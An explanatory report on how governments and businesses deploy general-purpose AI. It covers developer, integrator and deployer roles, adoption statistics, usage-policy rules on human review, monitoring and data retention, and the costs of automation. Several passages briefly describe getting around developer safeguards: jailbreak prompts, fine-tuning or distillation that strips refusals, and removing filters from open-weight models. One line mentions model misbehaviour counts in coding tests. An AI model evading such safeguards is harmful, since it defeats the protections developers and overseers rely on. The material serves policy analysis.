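# Why governments and businesses adopt general-purpose AI, and how their choices shape its safety

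## Who decides how a general-purpose AI system is used

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many tasks and that people adapt to particular uses after training. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and can summarise contracts, translate letters, write software or answer customers. A small number of companies train such models; MIT's *AI Developer (General-Purpose AI)* gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples. Banks, hospitals, shops, tax offices and ministries use the models, usually without having helped build them.

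The safety of a general-purpose AI system depends on both the company that trains it and the organisation that installs it. The company influences how often the system errs and which requests it refuses. The organisation chooses the system's task, what data and money it can access, and whether a person checks the result before it takes effect. Governments and businesses make these choices for ordinary reasons of cost, speed and competition, and some of the people affected have no say in them.

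### From developer to claimant

A home insurer that wants to settle water-damage claims faster might buy a claims product from a software firm rather than train a model itself. The software firm builds the product on a language model it rents through a cloud company.

The company that trained the model is the developer. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) describes how developers often give access to their models through cloud services, so a cloud reseller is frequently next in the chain. The software firm is an integrator. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to policy records and payment systems, and sells the result. The insurer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work (European law has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer"). Its claims handlers work alongside the system. The policyholder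 with the wet ceiling is last, and their only contract in the chain is with the insurer.

Supply chains vary, and one large technology company may be developer, integrator and deployer at once, as *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) points out. Another firm may fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on specialised data such as ten years of claims files. An insurer with its own programmers could rent the model directly and do the integrator's work itself. It could also download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own machines, where no developer or reseller can monitor or cut off its use.

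### Assistance, automation and agents

The insurer can use the same model to assist a handler or to automate her work. If she pastes in a plumber's report and asks for a summary, the model assists her. Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. In this case, the system would read the report and set the payout without the handler opening the file. Many arrangements fall in between, such as when the system proposes an amount and a handler clicks to approve it. Whether that still counts as assistance depends on whether she checks anything before she clicks, which is hard to see from outside.

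To automate a whole claim, the insurer needs an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as email, databases or code. The OECD defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment, often autonomously, and uses "agentic AI" only for several coordinated agents that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. The insurer's agent opens the claimant's email and photographs, looks up the policy, confirms that it covers burst pipes, writes back for a missing invoice and compares the invoice with a table of local repair prices. Then it instructs the bank to pay, or sends a letter of refusal. A mistake by the agent can therefore lead to a payment or a refusal without going through an employee.

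### Why generality moves decisions downstream

Suppliers of older software decided in advance much of how it would be used. For example, a firm that builds a fraud score for home insurers trains it on past claims. The firm knows that customers will enter a claim and get a number back, and it can measure the error rate on the kind of claim they will enter.

The developer of a general-purpose model trains it before anyone has decided how it will be used. The same model may settle insurance claims, draft advertisements and help pupils with algebra. The developer can test for hazards that arise across many uses, such as disinformation and help with writing malware, which are Teichmann's examples. But it cannot measure how often the model misjudges water stains in a particular insurer's claims, because it has neither the claims files nor the policy wording.

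No one can say what error rate is acceptable without knowing how the model will be used and whether people will check its output. Suppose an insurer's model misreads one repair invoice in fifty. If it summarises invoices for handlers who open every one anyway, the insurer loses a little time. If it settles 40,000 claims a year without human review, about 800 of them will be wrong. The insurer alone decides which of these ways to use the same model.

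Teichmann bases his account of who should carry which duty partly on this point about control. Deployers control who uses the system, for what tasks and with what human checks, while the developer cannot itself ensure that a person is monitoring it. The argument has limits, because the developer still decides how capable the model is, what it refuses by default, which uses its contractual usage policy forbids and how much access outsiders get. These settings apply to all customers, though, and a customer that settles claims needs many more specific to that work.

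### Ten decisions about one claims agent

The table lists the main choices behind the insurer's agent and who typically makes each one. The division varies by contract, and an insurer that builds its own system also makes the integrator's choices.

| Decision | What it means for the claims agent | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | How well the model reads documents, which requests it refuses | Developer, in training |
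| Model and version | Which model runs the agent, when a newer one replaces it | Integrator, from what developer and reseller offer |
| Scope | Burst pipes only, or fire and theft as well | Insurer's management |
| Instructions | How to tell a sudden leak from slow wear | Integrator writes the core, insurer adds its own rules |
| Data access | Policy records, past claims, perhaps bank details | Insurer, within the connections the integrator has built |
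| Payment limit | The largest sum the agent may pay without approval | Insurer |
| Share of cases reviewed | Every refusal, or one claim in twenty | Insurer |
| Appeals | Whether a claimant can reach a person, and what that person may overturn | Insurer, within insurance law |
| Logging | Which steps the system records, who reads the record | Integrator builds the log, insurer decides how to use it |
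| Shutdown | When to stop the agent, and who then handles the claims | Insurer; integrator, reseller or developer can also end the service |

The insurer helps make eight of the ten decisions, but upstream choices limit its options. For example, it cannot read a log that the product never writes, or keep using a model version that the developer has retired.

The settings also interact. If handlers review a random one in twenty claims, they will find about 40 of the 800 wrong settlements, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate but leaves about 760 undetected. Appeals will reveal some of those, but mostly the ones where a claimant lost money and noticed, since few people appeal against an overpayment. A payment limit caps what the insurer can lose on any one claim but doesn't help a claimant whom the agent wrongly refused. An insurer could therefore choose settings that protect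 its own money quite well but leave its customers poorly protected.

A large insurer would probably make most of these decisions in a meeting, but smaller organisations often leave them to a supplier or to individual staff. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its American small-business programme in August 2026. Of the owners who used AI, 54% used features built into software such as QuickBooks or Microsoft 365 (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*), and about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Owners who have taken a business course are not typical, and others may well be less likely to have a policy.

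*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some employees had therefore started using AI without their firm formally adopting it. In 2021, before the current models, 53% of the EU enterprises that used AI had already bought ready-to-use commercial software or systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

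### How many organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau publishes the most frequent official figures on business use of AI. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels that each answer every twelve weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. The new wording caused that jump, so combining the two series would show a boom that did not happen.

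On the wider question, adoption rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Firms had somewhat underestimated their future use of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the surveys from December to May, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months.

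The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new question, which Willison (2026) reproduces in full in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the term used to be AI. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. In the first, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has established whether the new name caused the rise. The early October figure is safer to compare with earlier months.

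The national rate weights every business equally, regardless of size. The 18% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* rises to 32% when businesses are weighted by employment. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison calculates an average of 40.7% over the six surveys to early October. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 33.9% of businesses in finance and insurance, the claims agent's sector, used AI in the spring, compared with 19.8% nationally.

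European offices count differently, leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees and asking about a list of technologies. Eurostat's list includes text mining, computer vision, speech recognition, language generation and machine learning, according to CDE Almería. On that basis, 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, with Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The OECD also estimated 20% for its member countries in 2025, and 52% for firms with 250 or more employees, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

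A newer national figure, from Germany, is much higher. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from the German statistical office Destatis, puts AI use at 37% of firms with ten or more employees, up from 26% a year earlier. The rate was 73% among large firms and 33% among those with 10 to 49 employees. The American rate includes the smallest businesses and covers only the previous two weeks, so German firms are not necessarily ahead of American ones.

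Adoption figures also depend on who answers the survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In all these surveys, "using AI" can mean anything from one employee with a chatbot to an agent that pays claims, and the official definitions also include a factory camera that sorts bottles. The figures are good evidence that adoption is rising, but they give little indication of how much organisations have delegated to AI.

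### How much of that use is automation

Measured by number of firms, businesses delegate rather little to AI. Two thirds of the AI-using businesses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* used it only to help people do tasks, and 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% of the owners who used AI used agents. A Eurobarometer survey found that 42% of smaller and mid-sized European companies used AI or algorithmic management, which covers systems that help managers with tasks, schedules or staffing. Most said that people make the decisions, and only 2% reported full automation, according to RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026).

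The pattern has been quite different when measured by volume of traffic. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports, classifies samples of Claude use. The September 2025 edition classified 77% of business use through the application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software call the model, as automation. The share was about 50% on Claude.ai, where people type into a chat window. According to the next edition, automation on Claude.ai had fallen to 45% by November 2025 but remained dominant in API traffic.

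The 77% figure is probably too high for 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation rose slightly in both channels in February 2026. PPC Land, a trade publication, described a sharp fall in the automated share of API traffic and attributed it to a change in how workflows are classified. According to Anthropic (2026), the June 2026 edition changed the sampling again and introduced a new classifier, so editions can be compared only roughly.

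The statistical offices and Anthropic could both be right. A statistical office counts each firm once, but a single integrator with a heavily used product can send more requests than thousands of firms whose staff ask for an occasional summary. Anthropic's sample also covers only its own models and leaves out what customers buy through cloud resellers. Anthropic classifies use from the exchange with the model, which may not show what the customer does with the output. The insurer's agent would look automated in that data even if a handler checked every payment before it went out.

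## What developers can and cannot control after a model is sold

A developer may see the requests sent to its model, but it rarely sees what a customer does with the answers. That limits its influence over an organisation such as the home insurer. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, write rules into the contract, check who is buying, screen requests, look for suspicious patterns and cut off access. Most of these measures depend on information that the customer holds, or that passes through another company's computers.

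### Behaviour trained into the model

Training is the one form of control that needs no further contact with the customer. A model rewarded in training for refusing requests for malware, for example, tends to refuse them wherever it runs. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, remove specific knowledge such as how to design a pathogen, and harden the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals.

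A developer can test a model before releasing it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was flagged for more serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is a useful improvement, but OpenAI measured it on its own work, so an insurer can learn little from it about how the model will handle claims.

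A model can also respond only to the text it is given. Asking it to draft a letter refusing a claim is ordinary office work if a claims handler has already made that decision, but may break the developer's rules if nobody has looked at the claim. The request can be worded identically in both cases, so training alone can't teach the model to distinguish them.

### What usage policies require in high-stakes work

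Developers therefore put rules about human review into their usage policies. This year's two largest sets of changes are in Anthropic's new policy, effective 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, and OpenAI's, effective 20 November.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas, including credit, housing, employment, medical care, public benefits and insurance. Before a customer acts on the model's recommendation about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the individual that AI helped produce the advice or decision. For machinery that could injure someone, Anthropic requires both a person who can stop the equipment at any time and safety limits that work independently of the model.

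The list includes deciding an insurance claim, except when the decision is wholly in the claimant's favour. The insurer's agent could therefore pay the full bill for a burst pipe without prior review, where the law allows it, but a handler would have to review every refusal and every reduced offer. An insurer that reviewed only a random one in twenty claims would break the policy, because most refusals would go unreviewed. The exception is sensible as protection for claimants, although it leaves the insurer to catch its own overpayments.

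The policy leaves the customer some room for interpretation. Anthropic exempts cases where the model applies a fixed rule without making a judgement about the individual, but the insurer itself decides which cases qualify. Refusing a claim because coverage expired last year would probably be exempt, while refusing one because the damage looks like slow wear would not.

The new policy is also broader. In 2025, Anthropic said its high-risk requirements applied only where the model's output was consumer-facing, not to dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, which makes it harder for an insurer to argue that its claims department is exempt because its work isn't consumer-facing.

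OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Insurance is one of the twelve areas listed, and the rule covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI includes no written exception for favourable outcomes, so the rule could literally be read to require review even when an insurer pays a claim in full. The policies do not require customers to tell the claimant about the AI. OpenAI also bars customers from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

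To enforce these rules fully, a developer would have to know whether the review takes place, and the review happens in the insurer's office. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues propose that model suppliers disclose whom they serve and that deployers test the results in context. Disclosure could help outsiders find out where a model is used, but an auditor would still need the insurer's records to learn whether anyone had read the file.

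### Identity checks and tiered access

A developer that knows its customers can offer different models or safeguards to different groups. Uuk and colleagues point out that a ban on high-stakes uses requires "know-your-customer" checks, like those banks carry out, because a developer can't apply a rule about hospitals without knowing which customers are hospitals.

OpenAI used to review its customers' applications as well as check their identities. In 2022, according to its policy changelog, businesses building on its models had to register their applications. That October OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval, and in November it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Platforms that give others direct access to its models now need its prior approval. A company doesn't need approval merely because its product contains a model, so the software firm that sells the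 claims agent would normally be exempt.

Developers apply stricter checks to their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but limits the related Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Security researchers and life scientists can also apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes.

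These checks establish who opened an account, but not who is using it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes misuse in which attackers stole or misappropriated business customers' credentials. Because these accounts have already passed the checks, the developer can recognise the misuse only from how the account is used.

### Screening requests and monitoring accounts

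A developer can screen requests automatically by running a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on the model's inputs and outputs. The developer can then block a request for malware before the customer receives an answer. The developer's systems need to read the text to screen it but don't have to keep it.

Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks, and between 51% and 84%, depending on the risk, agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would help. They singled out eight measures, including filtering, which was the only one of the eight that acts directly on customers' requests. However, the researchers assumed that companies would carry out each measure well and that competent regulators would oversee it, and only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry.

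Screening requests one at a time misses misuse spread across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they may point to a planned attack.

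A developer can connect separate conversations only if someone stores them. Many business customers have agreements for zero data retention, under which the developer deletes requests and answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals often want this because they have their own duties of confidentiality. The developer can still screen each request, but it can't go back a week later to compare requests.

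OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that try to detect patterns of misuse while leaving the customer in control of the data. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the content or holds its encryption keys, and automated systems search related interactions for misuse. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but can't read the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). They can decide from the alert whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the content to appeal. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

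Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse it over a rolling period and send alerts directly to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. This should work well if someone steals a bank's credentials, because the bank's security team wants to know. It looks weaker where the customer's own managers approved the misuse, since the alert would go to the organisation responsible.

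The two systems also target a narrow set of dangers. Anthropic's examples are offensive cyber work, biological weapons and stolen credentials. An AI agent that denied a thousand policyholders' claims without human review would show no signs of any of these.

### Suspension and the enforcement record

When a developer finds a breach, it can warn the customer, slow or suspend their access, or end the contract. To restrict access, the developer must control the service through which the customer reaches the model, or persuade whoever does to act.

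Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed roughly 3.5% of the bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% (1,700 of 52,000) to more than 10% (42,000 of 398,000). Anthropic may have banned more innocent users in 2026, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously.

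The figures don't separate businesses from individuals, or fraudsters from people in unsupported countries. They are evidence that Anthropic enforces its terms on a large scale, but they don't show whether any insurer, bank or employer has lost access for skipping human review.

Suspension also disrupts every customer that relies on the product. If a developer cuts off a product that handles insurance claims, claims keep arriving at every insurer that depends on it. Developers can also suspend access for reasons unrelated to a customer's conduct. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to a powerful model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for all non-US users, as Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported.

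### How the delivery route changes control

The table shows what a developer can usually see and do under each arrangement. More than one can apply at once, such as when an integrator rents a model from a cloud reseller under a zero-retention agreement.

| Delivery route | What the developer can see | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with data stored | Requests and answers for a limited period | Screen, compare requests over time, investigate, suspend |
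| Direct, with zero retention | Each request during processing, perhaps later alerts without content | Block single requests, suspend the account |
| Cloud reseller | Usually no customer content | Set conditions for the reseller to apply |
| Integrator's product | The integrator's traffic, often without the end user's identity | Suspend the integrator, and with it all the product's users |
| Isolated network | Nothing, unless the customer allows it | Agree terms beforehand, withhold new versions |
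| Open weights on the customer's machines | Nothing | Set licence terms, keep later models closed |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it into accounts the developer can't enter. According to AWS, the developer therefore can't see Bedrock's logs, customers' requests or the model's answers.

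A developer can still set rules for customers who buy its models through another company's cloud. Anthropic applies the policies for its strongest models wherever customers buy them. AWS's *Data retention* describes how this works for the Claude Fable models. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, so AWS keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them. AWS doesn't pass the content to Anthropic. Customers who haven't turned on the review setting get an error when they try to use the models, although some qualify for an exemption.

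So the developer can set the condition but has to trust the reseller to apply it. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that AWS might share statistics from its classifiers with developers, though not the underlying content. These statistics could reveal a rise in attempts to write malware, but the developer would need AWS's help to investigate any of them.

Integrators create another gap, because the developer may not know who uses their products, and those users may never have read the developer's policy. The claims software firm, for example, might send requests from thirty insurers through one account. The developer's terms still cover all thirty, just as Anthropic's usage policy applies to the end users of products that contain Claude. Some integrators publish the policy for their customers, but these copies can become outdated. Thomson Reuters, which sells software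 to lawyers and accountants, has hosted a version of Anthropic's rules that requires human review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. A reader who relied on it would miss the current requirements for insurance claims.

Developers lose most of their remaining control when a model runs on an isolated network. Some defence and intelligence agencies run software on classified networks with no connection to the internet. Unless the agency gives the developer's staff access, they can't screen requests, receive alerts or switch the model off. The written terms then matter more. OpenAI won't support mass domestic surveillance, or high-stakes decisions, including those over the use of force, made without appropriate human judgement. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, and its dispute with the Pentagon shows how contentious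 such terms can become. On an isolated network, either company would depend heavily on the agency's own account of whether it had followed the terms.

### Further training and open-weight models

A customer can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning might improve an insurer's results, but it can weaken the refusals the developer trained in. Uuk and colleagues therefore include restricting fine-tuning, or closely monitoring it, among their measures. A developer or reseller can do this while the model stays on its servers. In June 2026, AWS described automated tests that could fail a fine-tuning job if the adapted model's responses were inconsistent with the original developer's terms.

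People can also get around the safeguards by training a different model on the original model's answers. OpenAI prohibits this when the new model would substitute for its own, and warns that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, so safety is probably not its only purpose. If someone breaks the rule and trains such a model, OpenAI has no technical control over it.

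Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove any separate filter and train away the refusals. The developer can attach licence terms, but it has no record of requests from which to detect a breach, and it can't recall the copies. Uuk and colleagues include offering the model through a monitored service before publishing its parameters as a partial remedy. The developer can then discover some kinds of misuse while it can still withdraw the model.

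A reseller can monitor open-weight models on its own servers, but it may see little reason to, because customers who dislike monitoring could run the models elsewhere. AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models.

A developer's loss of control over a model reduces safety more for some uses than for others. For cyberattacks, it removes screening and account monitoring that might have stopped an attacker. It matters less for the insurer's claims agent, because the developer of a hosted model couldn't see whether handlers reviewed refusals either. Open weights also let the insurer keep claimants' data on its own machines, and no developer or foreign government can switch off the model remotely.

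### What strict terms cost a developer

A developer that refuses a use, or attaches an unwelcome condition to it, may lose the customer to a less strict rival. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' data retention even for organisations with zero-retention arrangements, including those that used Claude through AWS, Google or Microsoft, as Anthropic explained at the time. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, objected that the whole value of AWS's Bedrock had been its neutral position between companies and model developers, according to InfoQ (2026).

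In an August report that Axios quotes, Anthropic wrote that its data retention requirement could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero retention for its most advanced models. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers hold their own data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described this as a reversal after pressure from business customers.

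OpenAI's announcement probably wasn't the only cause. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, many of whom, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept. That work must have started before the announcement. Still, customers such as banks can bargain harder when another developer offers what they want.

Under the resulting compromise on monitoring, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system is ready. AWS says this arrangement lasts until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. In the meantime, Anthropic will not have stored data from these customers, which it had called essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

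Competition doesn't always weaken developers' terms. If a few developers supply most customers, they can make a safeguard normal by adopting similar rules, even without an agreement. Baker Donelson, a law firm, noted that OpenAI's 2025 rule on licensed professional advice mirrored revisions that Anthropic had announced that August. Both companies now require human review in insurance, credit, housing and employment, so an insurer that wants to avoid it gains little by switching between them. The developers of the strongest models also have bargaining power. AWS customers, for example, must accept human review to use Fable. Some large customers want stricter safeguards. Security chiefs from the biggest American banks helped design Anthropic's new system, partly because stolen credentials threaten the banks too.

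This is a reasonable case for shared standards, but the rules on human review are a weak test of it. A developer loses few sales by requiring human review if customers expect nobody to check. Customers could not quietly ignore the condition on data retention, and OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to it. Joint terms would be more effective if they required evidence of compliance, such as review records that an outside auditor could inspect. Developers would have to agree on them without breaking competition law, and a customer determined to avoid them could still run an open-weight model.

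## Why automating a task looks cheap to the organisation that does it

An organisation that automates a task keeps the wages it saves but often bears only part of the harm from the system's mistakes. A home insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may have to deal with a complaint and pay late. The policyholder lives with a damp ceiling in the meantime, or gives up and pays for the repair herself. The insurer can therefore profit from automation even when the extra errors cost its customers more than it saves.

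### The cost of one case

To compare a person with an AI system, an organisation can work out what each costs it per case:

*running cost + review cost + (error rate × harm per error × share of the harm the organisation bears)*

The running cost is the worker's wage or the AI bill, and the review cost is the pay of anyone who checks the work. The part in brackets is the expected cost of errors. The organisation bears its share of the harm through compensation, rework and lost customers. Setting that share to 100% gives the cost to society, which includes the harm to everyone else.

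The figures in this example are invented. A person costs £6 a case and gets 2% of cases wrong. An AI system costs £0.80 a case, including review, and gets 6% wrong. Each error does £200 of harm, of which the organisation bears a quarter.

| Cost per case (invented figures) | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Running and review cost | £6.00 | £0.80 |
| Expected harm | 2% × £200 = £4.00 | 6% × £200 = £12.00 |
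| Organisation's quarter of the harm | £1.00 | £3.00 |
| **Total for the organisation** | **£7.00** | **£3.80** |
| **Total for society** | **£10.00** | **£12.80** |

Automating cuts the organisation's cost from £7.00 to £3.80 a case, a saving of £3.20. But the harm to other people rises from £3 to £9 a case, so society as a whole loses £2.80. Economists call this harm an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Over 40,000 cases a year, the organisation gains £128,000 and other people lose £240,000. The manager who approves the system needn't be careless or mistaken, because it does lower the organisation's own costs.

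Managers can also get the calculation wrong. They know the wage and the software bill, but they can learn the error rate only by checking cases. If a manager assumed that the AI made errors as often as her staff did, she would expect it to cost £1.80 a case, less than half the true figure.

The example leaves out the cost of setting up the system. If that were £200,000, the organisation would recover it in about 19 months at 40,000 cases a year, but would need more than 15 years at 4,000. This is probably one reason large organisations automate more. The example also leaves out benefits to customers. If they got an answer in minutes instead of weeks, and valued that at more than £2.80 each, society would gain from the automation despite the extra errors.

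### What would close the gap

If the organisation had to pay for more of the harm, it would keep the person only once its share passed 65%. At 65%, the person and the AI would each cost it £8.60 a case.

A more accurate AI would also be better for society, once its error rate fell below 4.6%. But the organisation would save money at any error rate up to 12.4%, so it has little reason to wait for a better model. With the original error rates, the AI is cheaper for society if an error does less than £130 of harm, but cheaper for the organisation if an error does up to £520.

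The organisation could also keep the AI and check its work more thoroughly. Suppose an extra £2 of review per case halved the error rate to 3%. The total cost to society would fall to £8.80, which is lower than with either the person or the lightly checked AI. But the organisation's own cost would rise from £3.80 to £4.30, so it would have a financial reason to skip the extra review.

| Organisation's share of the harm | Person | AI, light review | AI, extra review |
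|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £7.00 | **£3.80** | £4.30 |
| 40% | £7.60 | £5.60 | **£5.20** |
| 70% | £8.80 | £9.20 | **£7.00** |
| 100% | £10.00 | £12.80 | **£8.80** |

The table gives the organisation's cost per case, with its cheapest option in bold. The extra review pays for itself once the organisation bears a third of the harm. Somewhat stricter liability could therefore make an organisation automate more carefully, long before liability was strict enough to make it give up automation. This depends on reviewers continuing to catch half the errors, which is hard when most of what they see is correct.

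### So-so automation

The example also treats the £6 wage as a saving for society, which is right only if the displaced worker finds something equally useful to do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains when automation is likely to reduce the demand for workers.

They distinguish two effects of automation. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it, but it also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for people in the tasks that remain. The wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour, equals value added (roughly, what an industry earns after paying its suppliers) multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation always lowers labour's share in the industry that automates, so the wage bill rises only if value added grows enough to more than offset the smaller share.

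In the model, the tasks in an industry lie along a line of length one, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest, up to the line's end at *N*. In the simplest version, labour's share is *N* − *I*. Automation raises *I*, and inventing new tasks for people raises *N*.

In another invented example, an industry has £100 million of value added and people do 60% of the tasks, so the wage bill is £60 million. Automation then lowers labour's share to 57%. Value added would have to grow by 5.3% to keep the wage bill at £60 million. If the new machines raised value added by only 1%, the wage bill would fall to about £57.6 million.

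Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when the technology is good enough to replace workers but adds little to productivity, according to Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019). They consider the risk greatest when the workers were already cheap and the machine is only slightly better. For instance, if a worker cost £6 a case and an AI system that erred as often cost £5.50, a firm would have reason to replace the worker to save 50p a case.

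Acemoglu's examples in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* are self-service checkouts and automated telephone menus. At a self-service checkout, the customer does the scanning that a cashier used to do. The shop saves a wage, but the customer's time doesn't appear in its accounts.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument is mainly about workers, but errors can make the problem worse. The AI in the first example looks far better than so-so to the organisation because it cuts the running cost from £6 to £0.80. It is worse than the worker it replaces, though, once the harm to other people is included.

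New tasks are the main reason for optimism. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite evidence that about half of American employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But they also estimate that in the last three decades of their data, automation displaced workers faster than before, while new tasks appeared more slowly. They infer this from changes in labour's share of each industry's income, which other factors could also affect. The data also predate today's language models, so the study explains how general-purpose AI could reduce demand for labour but doesn't show that it has.

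### How the price of AI work is moving

Automation is less likely to be so-so if AI becomes much cheaper or much better than the worker. Developers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes, so the cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses.

Two recent studies give very different impressions of how quickly AI is getting cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds price indices from 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

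| What the measure follows | Period | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 7% a year | Zhu |
| Price per token for the same capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down about 40% a year | Zhu |
| Cost of reaching the same benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Down roughly 80–90% a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of running the best model available | Varies by benchmark | Up 3 to 18 times a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
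| Cost of a completed task for the same capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | No clear rise or fall | Zhu |

The first two figures differ because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. A customer therefore saves little by keeping the old model but gets more capability for the money by switching. Zhu measured this by estimating each model's capability from its benchmark scores and comparing prices at the same level of capability.

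The 40% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu found signs that some models may have seen the questions in six of the benchmarks during training. Without those six, the estimated fall is 29% a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from no fall. The index fell in steps as new models appeared in 2025, and did not fall between January and July 2026. These are list prices, so large customers with discounts may have seen a different trend.

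Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which depends on the number of tokens as well as their price. Recent models often use more tokens, especially those that reason at length before they answer. The researchers give this as one reason they found a slower decline than some earlier studies of token prices alone. But newer models sometimes reach the same result with far fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, a newer model needed 5 million. The cost fell by a factor of about three, much less than the number of tokens did, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive.

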